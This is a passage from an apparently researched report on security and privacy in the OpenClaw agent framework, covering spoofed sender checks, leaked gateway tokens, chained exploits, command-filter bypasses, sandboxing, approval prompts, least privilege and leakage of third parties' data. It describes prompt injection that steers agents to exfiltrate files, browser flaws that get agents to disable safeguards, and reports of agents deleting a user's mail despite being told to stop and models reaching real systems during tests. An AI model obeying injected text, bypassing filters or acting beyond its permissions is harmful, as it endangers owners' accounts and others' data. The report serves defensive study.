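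Email is text that a tool fetches, so it belongs to the context window, which has only 11 advisories. A ranking by advisory counts alone would therefore have put email near the bottom.

### Checking who sent a message

Nextcloud Talk, a chat program that organisations can run on their own servers, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change at any time. OpenClaw's adapter checked both against the owner's allowlist and accepted a match on either. If the owner had put "alice" on the list, anyone who changed their display name to "alice" could give the agent orders.

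GitHub Advisory Database's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) rates this flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. It affected only owners who had installed the optional Nextcloud Talk plugin. The US government's National Vulnerability Database classifies it as incorrect authorization in *CVE-2026-28474* (2026).

The fix removed the display name from the check. Suwansathit and colleagues note that the old code had a separate result for a match by name, so the developers had deliberately allowed such matches as a convenience. The developers had not considered that a stranger could choose a matching name.

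The Telegram adapter had the same flaw with usernames. Telegram gives every account a permanent number, but usernames are optional, and their holders can give them up. An owner who authorised a friend's username would unknowingly have authorised whoever claimed it later. Steinberger lost his own username on X this way during the first renaming.

OpenClaw's tests did not catch the problem because one of them required the faulty behavior. It checked that the adapter let in messages from a listed username, and it passed. After the fix, the developers kept the test but reversed the expected result. This is a serious limit on Steinberger's practice of relying on tests that agents write, because a test based on the same mistaken rule as the code will pass despite the mistake.

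Requiring account numbers would have locked out people whom owners had listed by username, so OpenClaw's repair tool looks up each username and replaces it with the account's number. The owner should check the result, because if a username has already changed hands, the tool will make the new holder's access permanent.

By February, 13 advisories had recorded this error, which also appeared in the adapters for Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. Each adapter had its own code for checking senders, and each time the developer used the readable name instead of the permanent ID. The researchers recommend a single identity check that every adapter must use. They believe such a check, reviewed once, would have prevented all 13 flaws.

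Another ten advisories from the February set concern messages that did not come from the chat platform. Many platforms deliver messages by sending a web request, called a webhook, to an address on the owner's server. Anyone who discovers the address can send a similar request. To prevent forgeries, the platform computes a signature from the message and a secret it shares with the adapter, and the adapter repeats the computation to check that the signatures match. Some OpenClaw adapters skipped this check, often because of an exception for requests that seemed to come from the same machine or from a proxy (a program that forwards traffic). The adapter for the telephone service Twilio documented its exception as an option and described it as "less secure". After the repairs, the adapters always check the signature.

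The gateway had a similar weakness. According to Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw*, an outsider could bypass its login when the owner ran it behind a common type of proxy. The proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, so requests it forwards from the internet can look local. A local address therefore doesn't prove who sent a request.

A developer can test each channel with a harmless request, such as asking the agent for the time:

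1. Send the request from an account that is not on the allowlist. The agent should not respond.
2. Give that account the same display name as an authorised user and send the request again. The agent should still not respond.
3. Change the display name of the authorised account. The agent should continue to accept its messages, because the permanent ID has not changed.
4. Send the webhook address a request without a valid signature, once from outside and once from the same machine. The adapter should reject both.

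The third test is easy to leave out, but it shows that the adapter uses the permanent ID. An adapter that fails it has probably matched on the name. A valid signature doesn't replace the first three tests, because it proves only that the message came through the platform, not that the agent should obey the sender.

### How a link could give away the gateway's token

The most widely reported OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-25253, was in the management page. An attacker who got an owner to click a link could take over the gateway and run commands on the owner's computer. Security researchers call this one-click remote code execution, or RCE.

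CyberInsider's *Critical 1-click RCE bug in OpenClaw enables full system takeover* describes how three pieces of code combined to cause the bug. The first read the gateway's address from the link that opened the page and stored it without checking it. The second connected to that address as soon as the page loaded, and the third sent the owner's gateway token as part of the connection. An attacker could therefore create a link that set their own server as the gateway, and the page would send the token there.

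The security company depthfirst, which reported the flaw, points out in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* that each operation is safe in isolation. Its automated auditing tool found the problem by following the address from one piece of code to the next. A reviewer who read the three files separately, or only a recent change to one of them, could easily have approved them all.

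GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) describes an attack that stole a gateway's authentication token. It worked even on gateways that accepted only local connections, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection. It affected anyone who had logged in to the management page. With the token, an attacker could loosen the sandbox and tool settings and then run commands.

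MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official CVE record, dates from February 1 and gives a severity score of 8.8. It lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. In an assessment included in the record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, notes that a working demonstration existed but records no attacks on real users.

Since the fix, the owner must confirm a new gateway address before the page connects to it. This stops the silent leak, but it still relies on the owner to recognise a false address. Anthropic's experiment with permission requests showed that people often approve dangerous ones, so a fixed list of permitted addresses would be safer. An owner who may have opened such a link also needs to replace the token, because the fix does not cancel a stolen copy.

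The same page had another token problem a few weeks later. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's dashboard leaked gateway auth material via browser URL/query and localStorage* (2026) reports that the Mac app put the gateway's token and password in the page's web address, and that the page then saved the token in browser storage that scripts could read. Browsers keep addresses in their history, so an address should never contain a credential.

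### Three flaws that led to control of the host

Suwansathit and colleagues describe a similar leak inside the framework and show how it could have led from one tool call to control of the owner's machine:

1. The code that sends messages let its caller choose which gateway to connect to.
2. A tool available to the model accepted the same choice. Connecting to a gateway includes sending the token, so a misled model could have delivered the token to an attacker's server.
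3. Anyone with the token could use the route for running commands to change the approval settings as well. An attacker could have added a program to the list of approved commands, and OpenClaw would then have run it without asking the owner.

No single check covered the whole path, and each part relied on an assumption about another. The connection code was written as if its callers were trustworthy, and the tool as if nobody would give it a hostile address. The command route let anyone allowed to request a command also change the rules for commands.

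OpenClaw closed the path at both ends. Tools can now connect only to the gateway on the same machine or to a remote one the owner has configured. According to the change log entry in OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): block node.invoke exec approvals*, the command route no longer reaches the approval settings.

The study calls this a complete path for an attacker without a login, built from flaws of individually moderate or high severity. The official records support a more limited claim. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026), which covers the first repair, rates the flaw 7.6 (high). It describes the usual result as a failed connection and does not mention the token. It also says an attacker needs some way to trigger the tool, so an arbitrary internet user normally could not exploit the flaw. An attacker without a login would therefore have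 had to influence the model first, for example through prompt injection.

For the last step, the study also cites GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Node Invoke Approval Bypass* (2026), which describes a different flaw. A logged-in client could mark its own command as already approved, and the machine that ran the command accepted that mark. The flaw, CVE-2026-28466, is rated critical. The fix removes such marks from incoming requests and accepts an approval only if it matches a stored record for the same device.

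The study cites the advisory for CVE-2026-25253 for the first step of the chain, but that vulnerability is not part of the chain either. The fix that the study names is for a different vulnerability, which GitHub lists as CVE-2026-26322. Both flaws let outside text set where the framework connected, but CVE-2026-25253 was in the management page and CVE-2026-26322 was in the agent's tools. Version 2026.1.29 fixed only the page, so owners needed version 2026.2.14 to fix the tools as well.

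Surveys and news articles often copy CVE numbers from one another, so a developer should check each number before relying on it. The official record, such as NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), gives the affected versions and links to the project's advisory. If the fix in the advisory differs from the one in the survey, the survey has probably confused two flaws.

Such combinations are not rare in OpenClaw. A March advisory in the GitLab Advisory Database describes two flaws that made each other more dangerous: a gateway route that let logged-in callers start and control agent sessions, and client programs that could approve risky requests automatically.

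To look for combinations, the developer can ask what an attacker would gain from each entry on the list, such as a token or the ability to change a setting, and then which other entries the attacker could exploit with it. Any path that ends at commands or credentials should have at least one barrier that does not depend on the model or on an earlier check. This takes more time than reviewing files one by one, but that kind of review would probably have missed CVE-2026-25253.

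### Browsers inside AI tools

Many AI coding tools now include a browser so that the agent can look up documentation or test the website it is building, and every page opened in that browser is an entry point for attackers. In November, *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reported a class of flaws, named EMBRACE, in Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Malicious pages could use these flaws to steal credentials, read local files and get agents to disable their own safeguards.

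These flaws matter even to developers whose agent framework has no browser, because they may be building it with one of these tools. A page that the coding agent opens during development could expose the credentials on the developer's machine.

OpenClaw's own browser tools had ten advisories in the February set, six of them high severity. Some concerned control connections that required no login, so another program could operate the browser, including any accounts open in it. Suwansathit and colleagues consider this equivalent to taking over the whole agent. A developer can check for this flaw by trying to connect to the browser's control port without a credential, from the same machine and from another one.

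### What users and developers report

Advisories cover flaws that the maintainers have accepted and published. Akhond and colleagues instead studied complaints and warnings from users and developers. They used two language models to select 1,218 candidates from more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026, and 162 of the candidates described a concrete security concern. They also read 358 GitHub issues with a security label and kept 180. Two people checked each item and assigned labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software weakness types. This produced 521 labels, 329 from Reddit and 192 from GitHub.

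| Category | Typical problem | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Missing logins or permissions that are too broad | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure | Private data in replies, logs or settings | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | Untrusted text that changes what the agent does | 87 | 16.7% |
| Execution | Unsafe skills, plugins or packages | 61 | 11.7% |
| Secrets | Poorly protected keys and passwords | 35 | 6.7% |
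| Network | Services open to outsiders | 22 | 4.2% |
| Resources | Loops that use up money or computing power | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | Missing logs or alerts | 18 | 3.5% |

Suwansathit and colleagues recorded where each flaw was, while Akhond and colleagues recorded what kind of weakness it was, so the rows do not correspond. Still, both results point to problems in checking who may do what. Such failures are the largest group of reports, and the two surfaces that perform most of these checks, the gateway and the channels, have about half of the advisories.

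A label is much weaker evidence than an advisory. It means that a post or issue contains evidence of a type of weakness, but the researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit it. One user wrote that OpenClaw had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The post alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause was a flaw in the framework, a setting the user had misunderstood, or a model that misread a request. A single post can also receive several labels, as did one that described an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, plaintext credentials and missing logs.

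The 35.3% also does not measure how common access problems are among installations. People post about failures they notice, so a silent data leak may never appear on Reddit, and companies often report problems privately. The study is more useful as a check on the advisories, since it includes misconfigurations and bad experiences that a maintainer would not publish an advisory about.

### What the advisory counts measure

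Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the context window, but this does not make prompt injection a minor risk, because OpenClaw's security policy excludes reports of prompt injection that do not also bypass an authentication, policy or sandbox boundary. OpenClaw has also published a stricter version of the policy that excludes prompt injection attacks altogether. If a researcher used prompt injection to make an agent email private files to a stranger, using only permissions the owner had granted, the problem would be serious but would not qualify for an advisory.

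According to VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools*, the project tells owners to assume that injected text can manipulate the agent. The maintainers have a practical reason to exclude prompt injection from their advisories. An advisory normally points to a version that fixes the flaw, and no version of OpenClaw can stop a model from obeying injected text. But the number of advisories therefore measures the flaws that the maintainers could fix in code, not the risk to users. Reports about gateways that owners have exposed to the internet are also out of scope.

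Advisory counts also depend on how reporters divide up a problem. The 13 sender-check flaws had one cause, but each affected adapter could get its own advisory. A framework with a single shared check would have had one advisory for the same mistake. Filing mistakes can also inflate a raw count. GitHub Advisory Database's *Duplicate Advisory* (2026) is a second notice for CVE-2026-25253, and the database withdrew this notice on the day it appeared.

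Severity ratings need similar caution. Mondoo's *GHSA-ccg8-46r6-9qgj* describes a flaw that lets a command run without the owner's approval. The flaw is rated medium because OpenClaw treats anyone logged in to the gateway as a trusted operator. CVE-2026-28466 also let a logged-in client skip the approval step, but it is rated critical. OpenClaw's assumption does not fit a company whose employees share one gateway, so such a company should reassess these ratings.

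Much of the growth in the total came from more people looking for vulnerabilities. Reporters filed 73 advisories in the first 17 days, 150 in the next 12 and 247 in the remaining 46. The daily rate rose from about four to more than twelve, then fell to about five. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the last 247 partly to a more mature reporting process and a wider community of researchers. AI tools have also made searching easier, and the OpenClaw project asks for vetted reports in its policy because of the volume of AI-generated scanner findings.

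The total of 470 dates from mid-April. Akhond and colleagues, whose Reddit data run to July, describe continuing reports, so the number must be higher by now. The current figure is available from the project's advisory page on GitHub, after excluding withdrawn entries. For an owner, it is more useful to know which advisories affect the installed version.

### AI authorship, haste or agent design

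Most of the flaws are familiar. Programs accepted changeable names as proof of identity and sent credentials to unchecked addresses long before AI wrote any code. OpenClaw differs from older software in three ways that might explain why it had so many flaws: an AI wrote nearly all of it, it grew very fast, and it is an agent.

The flaws resemble those that Deng and colleagues found in vibe-coded web applications. The requirement that sender checks use a permanent ID is a typical hidden security rule. The gateway address is a case of incomplete change propagation, because the January repair covered the management page but not the agent's tools. Coding agents also tend to copy flaws from similar code nearby, which could help explain why one error spread across so many adapters.

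But this resemblance does not prove that AI caused the flaws. Neither OpenClaw study traces the flawed lines to an AI or a person, and AI wrote nearly all of the code, so there is no human-written part of OpenClaw to compare. People make the same mistakes, particularly when several write similar adapters separately. Accepting display names also seems to have been a deliberate choice, and it is unclear whether Steinberger, another contributor or a coding agent made it.

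The evidence for haste is somewhat stronger. By February, about three months after its release, OpenClaw had advisories for 15 messaging platforms. Steinberger made over 200 commits a day in January, far more than one person could review carefully. Many of the fixes were also simple. In the Nextcloud Talk and Telegram adapters, the developers only had to delete the match by name, so a safe version would have taken no more work to write. Such flaws suggest that nobody considered how a stranger might use the feature.

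Haste and AI authorship are hard to separate, however, because coding agents made that speed possible. A careful team could use the same agents and spend the time it saved reviewing the code.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 security findings, 64% of which concerned tools that accepted input from the model without checking it. The papers that introduced five of the six projects date from 2023 or 2024, before the term "vibe coding" existed. Missing checks between model and tools are therefore common in agent software and can occur without vibe coding.

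The comparison has limits. The scanner read the code without running it, so its findings are unconfirmed and many may be false alarms, as in the audit by Deng and colleagues. Most of the six are research projects, whose developers may also have been in a hurry. An AI may have written some of the code the projects contained when they were scanned.

Few OpenClaw advisories concern attack surfaces that only agents have. The context window, the model provider and messages between agents account for 14 in total, or 3%. Akhond and colleagues give agent design a much larger role. They regard access, injection and execution, which make up 63.7% of their labels, as structural problems of agents, because an agent uses its permissions through tools that a model selects. This seems too broad, since the access category includes open gateways and weak passwords, which any server can have. But the 3% is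 probably too low, because the security policy excludes most prompt injection from the count.

Agent design explains the consequences of flaws better than it explains their number. A faulty sender check in a program that only forwards chat messages lets a stranger post a message, but the same fault in OpenClaw can let a stranger run commands and use the owner's accounts.

The most plausible explanation is that fast development with little review let ordinary mistakes into releases, and that the agent's powers made them dangerous. AI authorship contributed at least by making that pace possible. It is unclear whether the AI also made more mistakes per line than people would have. Popularity also affected the number of advisories, since OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks and attracted many security researchers. A little-known framework with the same flaws might have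 no advisories.

To test the effect of AI authorship more fairly, researchers could run the same audit on two frameworks with similar features, one written mainly by people and one mainly by AI, and compare the confirmed flaws per adapter. They could also have someone carefully review and fix half of the AI-written adapters before the audit, to show how many flaws review removes.

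## Limiting what an agent can run, read and reach

Text from an outsider does no harm until the agent acts on it, so the possible damage depends on what the agent can run, read and reach. The barriers meant to limit this vary from a sentence in the prompt to a separate computer with its own accounts.

An agent that sorts a small company's invoices might read incoming email, save each attached invoice in a folder for that supplier, and enter the amount in a spreadsheet. Anyone can email the agent, so an attachment could contain an instruction to send the company's files to a stranger.

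### Asking the model to behave

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as a rule against sending files outside the company. It prevents some mistakes by stating what the owner wants. But text that the model reads later can override it, and it can fail even without an attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Owners should still write such instructions, but should plan for them to fail at some point.

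### Human approval

A framework's code can hold each risky tool call until a person approves it. This stops any action the person recognises as wrong. Reviewing each call takes time and attention, and the check fails when people approve out of habit.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. There is better evidence from an experiment in which Anthropic planted dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic alternative to the prompts.

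By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover an interpreter, a program that runs any script it receives, so in practice they allow almost anything.

Approval prompts can also omit information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains.

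Reducing the number of approval requests is not enough to make people decide better, although fewer, better-placed requests are often proposed for that purpose. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately, while others set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules.

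Permission prompts seem to help more when they give the user better information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into the report. The agent then asks permission to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

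Eighty volunteers judged requests of this kind. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, 32.5% when they also saw the exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log, and 24.2% when the prompt connected these facts and stated the combined effect. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the most informative prompt and 16.3 seconds with the ordinary one. People are unlikely to spend half a minute on each of several hundred requests, so requests have to be rare if people are to read them properly.

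Even correctly refusing an agent's request may not be enough to enforce a limit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant refused several requests and watched the agent try another approach, but could not tell whether the new approach still respected the intended limit.

Some products have a second model review the agent's actions. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could not inspect or control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger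 but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic does not recommend the reviewer as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### Filters on command text

OpenClaw's allowlist for shell commands works on their text. It stops programs that the owner never approved, at the cost of a new entry whenever a task needs another program. The filter is also hard to get right. Between February 22 and 24, 2026, the developers repaired three ways around it:

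- The shell, the program that interprets commands, can join text across line breaks. The filter interpreted the breaks differently, so it could miss a second command inside an approved one.
- Some programs contain many tools and select one from the words that follow the program's name. If the owner chose to always allow one use of such a program, the filter stored the name of the whole program and later let other commands through.
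- The filter blocked dangerous options of otherwise safe programs by their full names. The programs also accepted abbreviations of those names, which the filter did not block.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three flaws to the assumption that a command's text shows what the command will do. But the shell rewrites parts of the text and starts a program, which interprets the rest by its own rules. A filter that interprets the text differently from the shell or the program can approve a command that does something else when it runs.

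A longer list of forbidden commands would not solve this, because the filter would still permit any form of a dangerous command that the list missed. OpenClaw's check on options had this problem, since it let through any option on neither its permitted list nor its forbidden list. The repaired filter expands abbreviations first and refuses any option that is unknown or ambiguous.

A filter that refuses whatever it cannot parse may block a harmless command, but the owner will notice and can approve it. With a list of forbidden commands, a gap can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

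This rule helps only if the filter detects that it cannot parse a command. In the line-break flaw, the filter parsed the text, but incorrectly. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore suggest starting approved programs directly and passing their arguments separately, so that the shell never interprets the text. The program can still do anything its arguments allow, so the allowlist should not include interpreters.

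### Tools with narrow functions

The invoice agent doesn't need a shell. A developer could give it one tool that saves an attachment and another that adds a row to the spreadsheet. The first tool would take a message number and a supplier from a fixed list, and its code would choose the folder. An injected instruction to upload the company's files would then fail, because neither tool can upload anything.

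Someone has to write and maintain each tool, and the agent can no longer improvise. If a supplier sends an invoice in an unusual format, the agent will have to leave it for a person. These drawbacks are usually minor for a repetitive task.

Narrow tools fail when they can do more than their developer intended. In February, OpenClaw had 30 advisories about tools for files and processes. Eight concerned file paths that led outside the permitted folder, often because the code checked the path before following links to other folders. Seven concerned web requests to internal addresses, which got past a block when written in an unusual notation. This is much the same mistake as in the command filter. The code should work out which file or address the request will reach, then check that file or address.

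Pirch and colleagues point out that a malicious skill can also replace a trusted tool with another program of the same name. The framework should therefore fix the set of tools before the agent starts and prevent skills from changing it.

### Containers

A container limits the damage when the agent needs a shell or when a tool has a flaw. Programs inside it can access only the files and network connections that the owner has shared with it. Sandboxing is optional in OpenClaw, and the gateway stays outside the sandbox even when sandboxing is on, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. The sandbox is described in the project's documentation as "not a perfect security boundary", but it materially limits access to files and processes, according to the same documentation.

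Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks. A sandbox should stop five of them, such as reading stored credentials and overwriting the agent's own code. All five worked on OpenClaw because it has no sandbox by default. None worked on Nanobot with its Linux sandbox turned on. IronClaw and NemoClaw each blocked four of the five, but small mistakes let the other through.

Containers also reduce the need for approvals, since commands inside one can run without a prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code, but notes that this depends on a correctly configured sandbox. Configuration is also the main burden, because each new capability may require the owner to share another folder or allow another address.

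OpenClaw's container gave less protection than its users assumed. OpenClaw passed its container settings to Docker, the program that creates the container, without checking them. Some of these settings could undo the isolation:

- One shared folders from the owner's machine with the container.
- Another connected the container directly to the machine's own network.
- Others turned off security restrictions that Linux normally applies to the container.

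The most dangerous setting gave the container access to the connection through which programs control Docker. A program inside the container could have used it to start a second container with access to the whole disk. An attacker first had to influence the settings, for example through a malicious plugin or an agent that could edit its own configuration.

The repair added 691 lines and removed six. OpenClaw now checks the settings before it creates a container and refuses to share certain sensitive folders or any folder that contains them. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude from the size of the repair that the isolation had come entirely from Docker's defaults. OpenClaw had done nothing to stop a setting from overriding those defaults.

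The repair still relies partly on a list of forbidden folders. The list in the study covers system folders and Docker's control connection, but not ordinary users' home folders, where they keep their documents. A short list of folders the container may share would be safer, for the same reason that refusing unknown commands is.

A container with open internet access can also send out every file it can read. Pirch and colleagues tested four frameworks, and only NemoClaw stopped the agent from fetching an arbitrary web address. They recommend that the same limits on outgoing data cover web requests, email, chat and shell commands.

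### Virtual machines

A container shares its kernel with the owner's machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and kernel on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that system still has to break through the software that simulates the hardware to reach the owner's machine.

Microsoft advises that containers often need extra hardening or a stronger sandbox when the agent may run hostile code. One option is a micro virtual machine, which starts faster than a full virtual machine and has fewer components to attack. Kata Containers runs each container inside one, so developers can keep using their existing container tools.

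A virtual machine uses more memory than a container, and its operating system needs its own updates. Escapes from a virtual machine are rare but possible, according to TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw*. The owner can also weaken the isolation by sharing a folder with the virtual machine or logging in to personal accounts inside it. A virtual machine protects the laptop, but if the invoice agent has the owner's email password, it can still access the mailbox.

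### A separate machine with separate accounts

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer. It recommends that organisations evaluating OpenClaw use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical one. They should give the agent its own credentials with few permissions, let it access only non-sensitive data, monitor it continuously, and have a plan for rebuilding the system. If an attacker takes full control of the agent, these measures keep the owner's files and accounts out of reach.

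Separate accounts matter at least as much as separate hardware. TechRadar rates a small dedicated computer, such as a Mac Mini, as providing only medium isolation, below a virtual machine, because it is a real machine with real credentials. If it is on the office network, it may also be able to reach other computers there.

This arrangement takes the most money and work, since the owner has to buy and maintain a machine and manage a second set of accounts. It also makes the agent less useful, because without the owner's data it cannot do much of the owner's work. The protection weakens each time owners give the agent another of their own passwords to make a task easier.

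### Least privilege for the invoice agent

OpenClaw users seem to agree that least privilege is the most important measure. Of the 543 security suggestions that Akhond and colleagues extracted from Reddit comments, 27% recommended least privilege, 17% isolation and 10% human approval. These figures don't measure how well the advice works.

For the invoice agent, least privilege could look like this:

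| | Full access | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything the owner can open, change or delete | New attachments (read only), the invoice folders (add only) and one spreadsheet (add rows only) |
| Commands | Any shell command | None; one tool to read messages, one to save attachments and one to add rows |
| Network addresses | Any | The mail server and the model provider |
| Accounts | The owner's mailbox, plus any account whose password or key is on the computer | A separate mailbox that receives only invoices, with permission to read but not send; a model key with a spending limit |

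The owner's mail service can forward invoices to the separate mailbox automatically. A credential broker can hold the mailbox password and the model key.

Suppose an attached invoice contains hidden instructions for the agent to send the company's files to an outside address and then delete them. An agent with full access could do both if it followed them. It could also search the owner's mail for password-reset messages, write to customers in the owner's name, and schedule a command to run again the next day. To recover, the owner would have to replace every credential on the computer and restore the files from a backup, which the agent might also have deleted.

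With least privilege, the same instruction could mislead the model just as easily, but the agent could open only invoices and would have no tool for sending or deleting files. The attacker could still make it save an invoice in the wrong folder or enter a false amount.

A false entry could be costly if someone pays suppliers straight from the spreadsheet. Human approval makes sense here because payments are few and their consequences are easy to show. Before each payment, the approver should see the original invoice, the amount, and whether the bank account matches the one on file for that supplier.

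Software that reads PDF files is complex, and an attacker could use a malicious invoice to exploit a flaw in it and run code without involving the model. The tool that opens attachments should therefore run in a container or virtual machine with no network access and no credentials.

### Testing the limits

A limit that exists only in a settings file may not work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

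The owner of the invoice agent can test its limits with harmless actions:

1. Put a dummy file outside the permitted folders, then try to read it and change it through each tool.
2. Try to contact a server that the owner controls but has not put on the list of approved addresses. Check the server's own log for the request.
3. Try to change the agent's settings and the container's settings from inside the container.
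4. Try to send a message from the agent's mailbox to another of the owner's accounts.

The owner should run these tests by calling the tools directly rather than through the model, because a model's refusal can make a missing limit appear to work. The owner should also check the file, the server and the receiving account directly. Pirch and colleagues monitored their test machines through the operating system's kernel, partly because an agent's later actions could undo the effects of earlier ones. They restored each machine to the same saved state before every test.

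The tests need repeating after each update and each new permission. An owner who gives the container access to another folder to fix a failed task may not notice what else that folder contains.

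## Protecting personal data that an agent handles

An agent can pass all of these tests and still reveal something it shouldn't. Suppose Maria lets her agent read her email and answer colleagues on Slack. Her brother emails her that he is having cancer surgery on Thursday and asks her to drive him to the hospital. When a colleague asks whether Maria can meet on Thursday, the agent replies that she can't because she is taking her brother to his operation.

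The colleague is an approved contact, the agent used only permissions Maria had granted, and the statement is true. No attacker was involved. Security controls limit who can reach the data, but privacy also depends on what an agent with legitimate access passes on.

### When a disclosure is appropriate

Researchers who study such cases mostly use contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004 that treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes each flow by five elements, which the table shows for Maria's case.

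| Element | The brother's email | The agent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The brother | The agent, on Maria's behalf |
| Recipient | Maria | A colleague |
| Subject (whose information it is) | The brother | The brother |
| Type of information | Health | Health |
| Condition of sharing | In confidence, so that Maria can drive him | None that he agreed to |

The subject and the type of information are the same in both flows, but the reply is inappropriate because it goes to a different recipient and breaks the condition under which the brother shared the news. The agent could have answered that Maria is busy on Thursday but free on Friday. But if Maria were applying for family leave, her employer might need to know about the operation, so a fixed list of secret topics can't handle both cases.

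People also disagree about whether some information should be shared. In *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a person reviewed 157 items that an AI had marked as private in a particular situation and agreed with 94.3% of the labels. The disagreements included whether hotel staff may learn a guest's preferences and whether a scholarship committee may see an applicant's detailed academic record. A developer can't settle such cases in advance, so the owner has to decide them.

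### Where the brother's email goes

The brother's email can spread well beyond Maria's inbox, even though OpenClaw keeps its data on a machine that the owner chooses.

Unless Maria runs the model herself, the email goes to the model provider. Wang and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among the providers that OpenClaw supports. Each provider has its own rules for handling the text, so switching models may change who holds her brother's medical news and for how long.

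The gateway keeps a transcript of each conversation, which can include file contents and command output as well as messages. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, editing or deleting a message does not change the transcript. If the brother had posted his news in a group chat that the agent follows and then deleted it, the message would remain in the transcript.

The agent may also save the news in its long-term memory, which OpenClaw reloads from text files at startup (*ZoneClaw*, 2026). A note that helped the agent plan Thursday could appear months later in a message to somebody else.

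OpenClaw puts all direct messages in a single session by default, so other people may share the user's conversation with the agent. If Maria's colleague can message the agent directly, the colleague's questions enter the same context window as Maria's own conversation. Group chats have separate sessions. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists leakage across users and contexts among the framework's main privacy problems.

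Maria's agent might also arrange the meeting with the colleague's agent. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) simulated such exchanges by giving two agents the memories of two invented people and a task to discuss. Leakage rose up to threefold when the conversation grew from one turn to six. The rates were low, with the leakiest model revealing about 4.7% of the facts it should have withheld. But the study tested only older open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how today's leading models would behave. Data shared with another agent can also leak from the system that stores it, as private messages did from Moltbook.

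Finally, the gateway's logs can contain summaries of tool results, errors and web addresses. OpenClaw always redacts logs and transcripts, and owners can add their own redaction patterns. Like secret scanners, though, such patterns are much less useful for text without a fixed format, such as a sentence about an operation.

Maria accepted these risks when she installed the agent, but her brother only wrote to her and may not know that she has one. The same is true of everyone else whose messages, contact details or calendar invitations the agent can read. With only the owner's permission, OpenClaw's Android app can also read the content of notifications, which often includes other people's messages.

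### OpenClaw compared with an ordinary service

People expect an online service to explain why it uses their data, limit who can see it, keep it only for a set time, delete it on request and name someone responsible. In early 2026, OX Security found that OpenClaw had no privacy policy and no clear accountability if something went wrong.

That has partly changed. OpenClaw's *Privacy Policy* (2026) took effect on August 2, but it covers only the mobile apps and the Chrome extension. It excludes the gateway and the AI provider, which handle most of the data in Maria's case. The table shows the situation as of November 2026.

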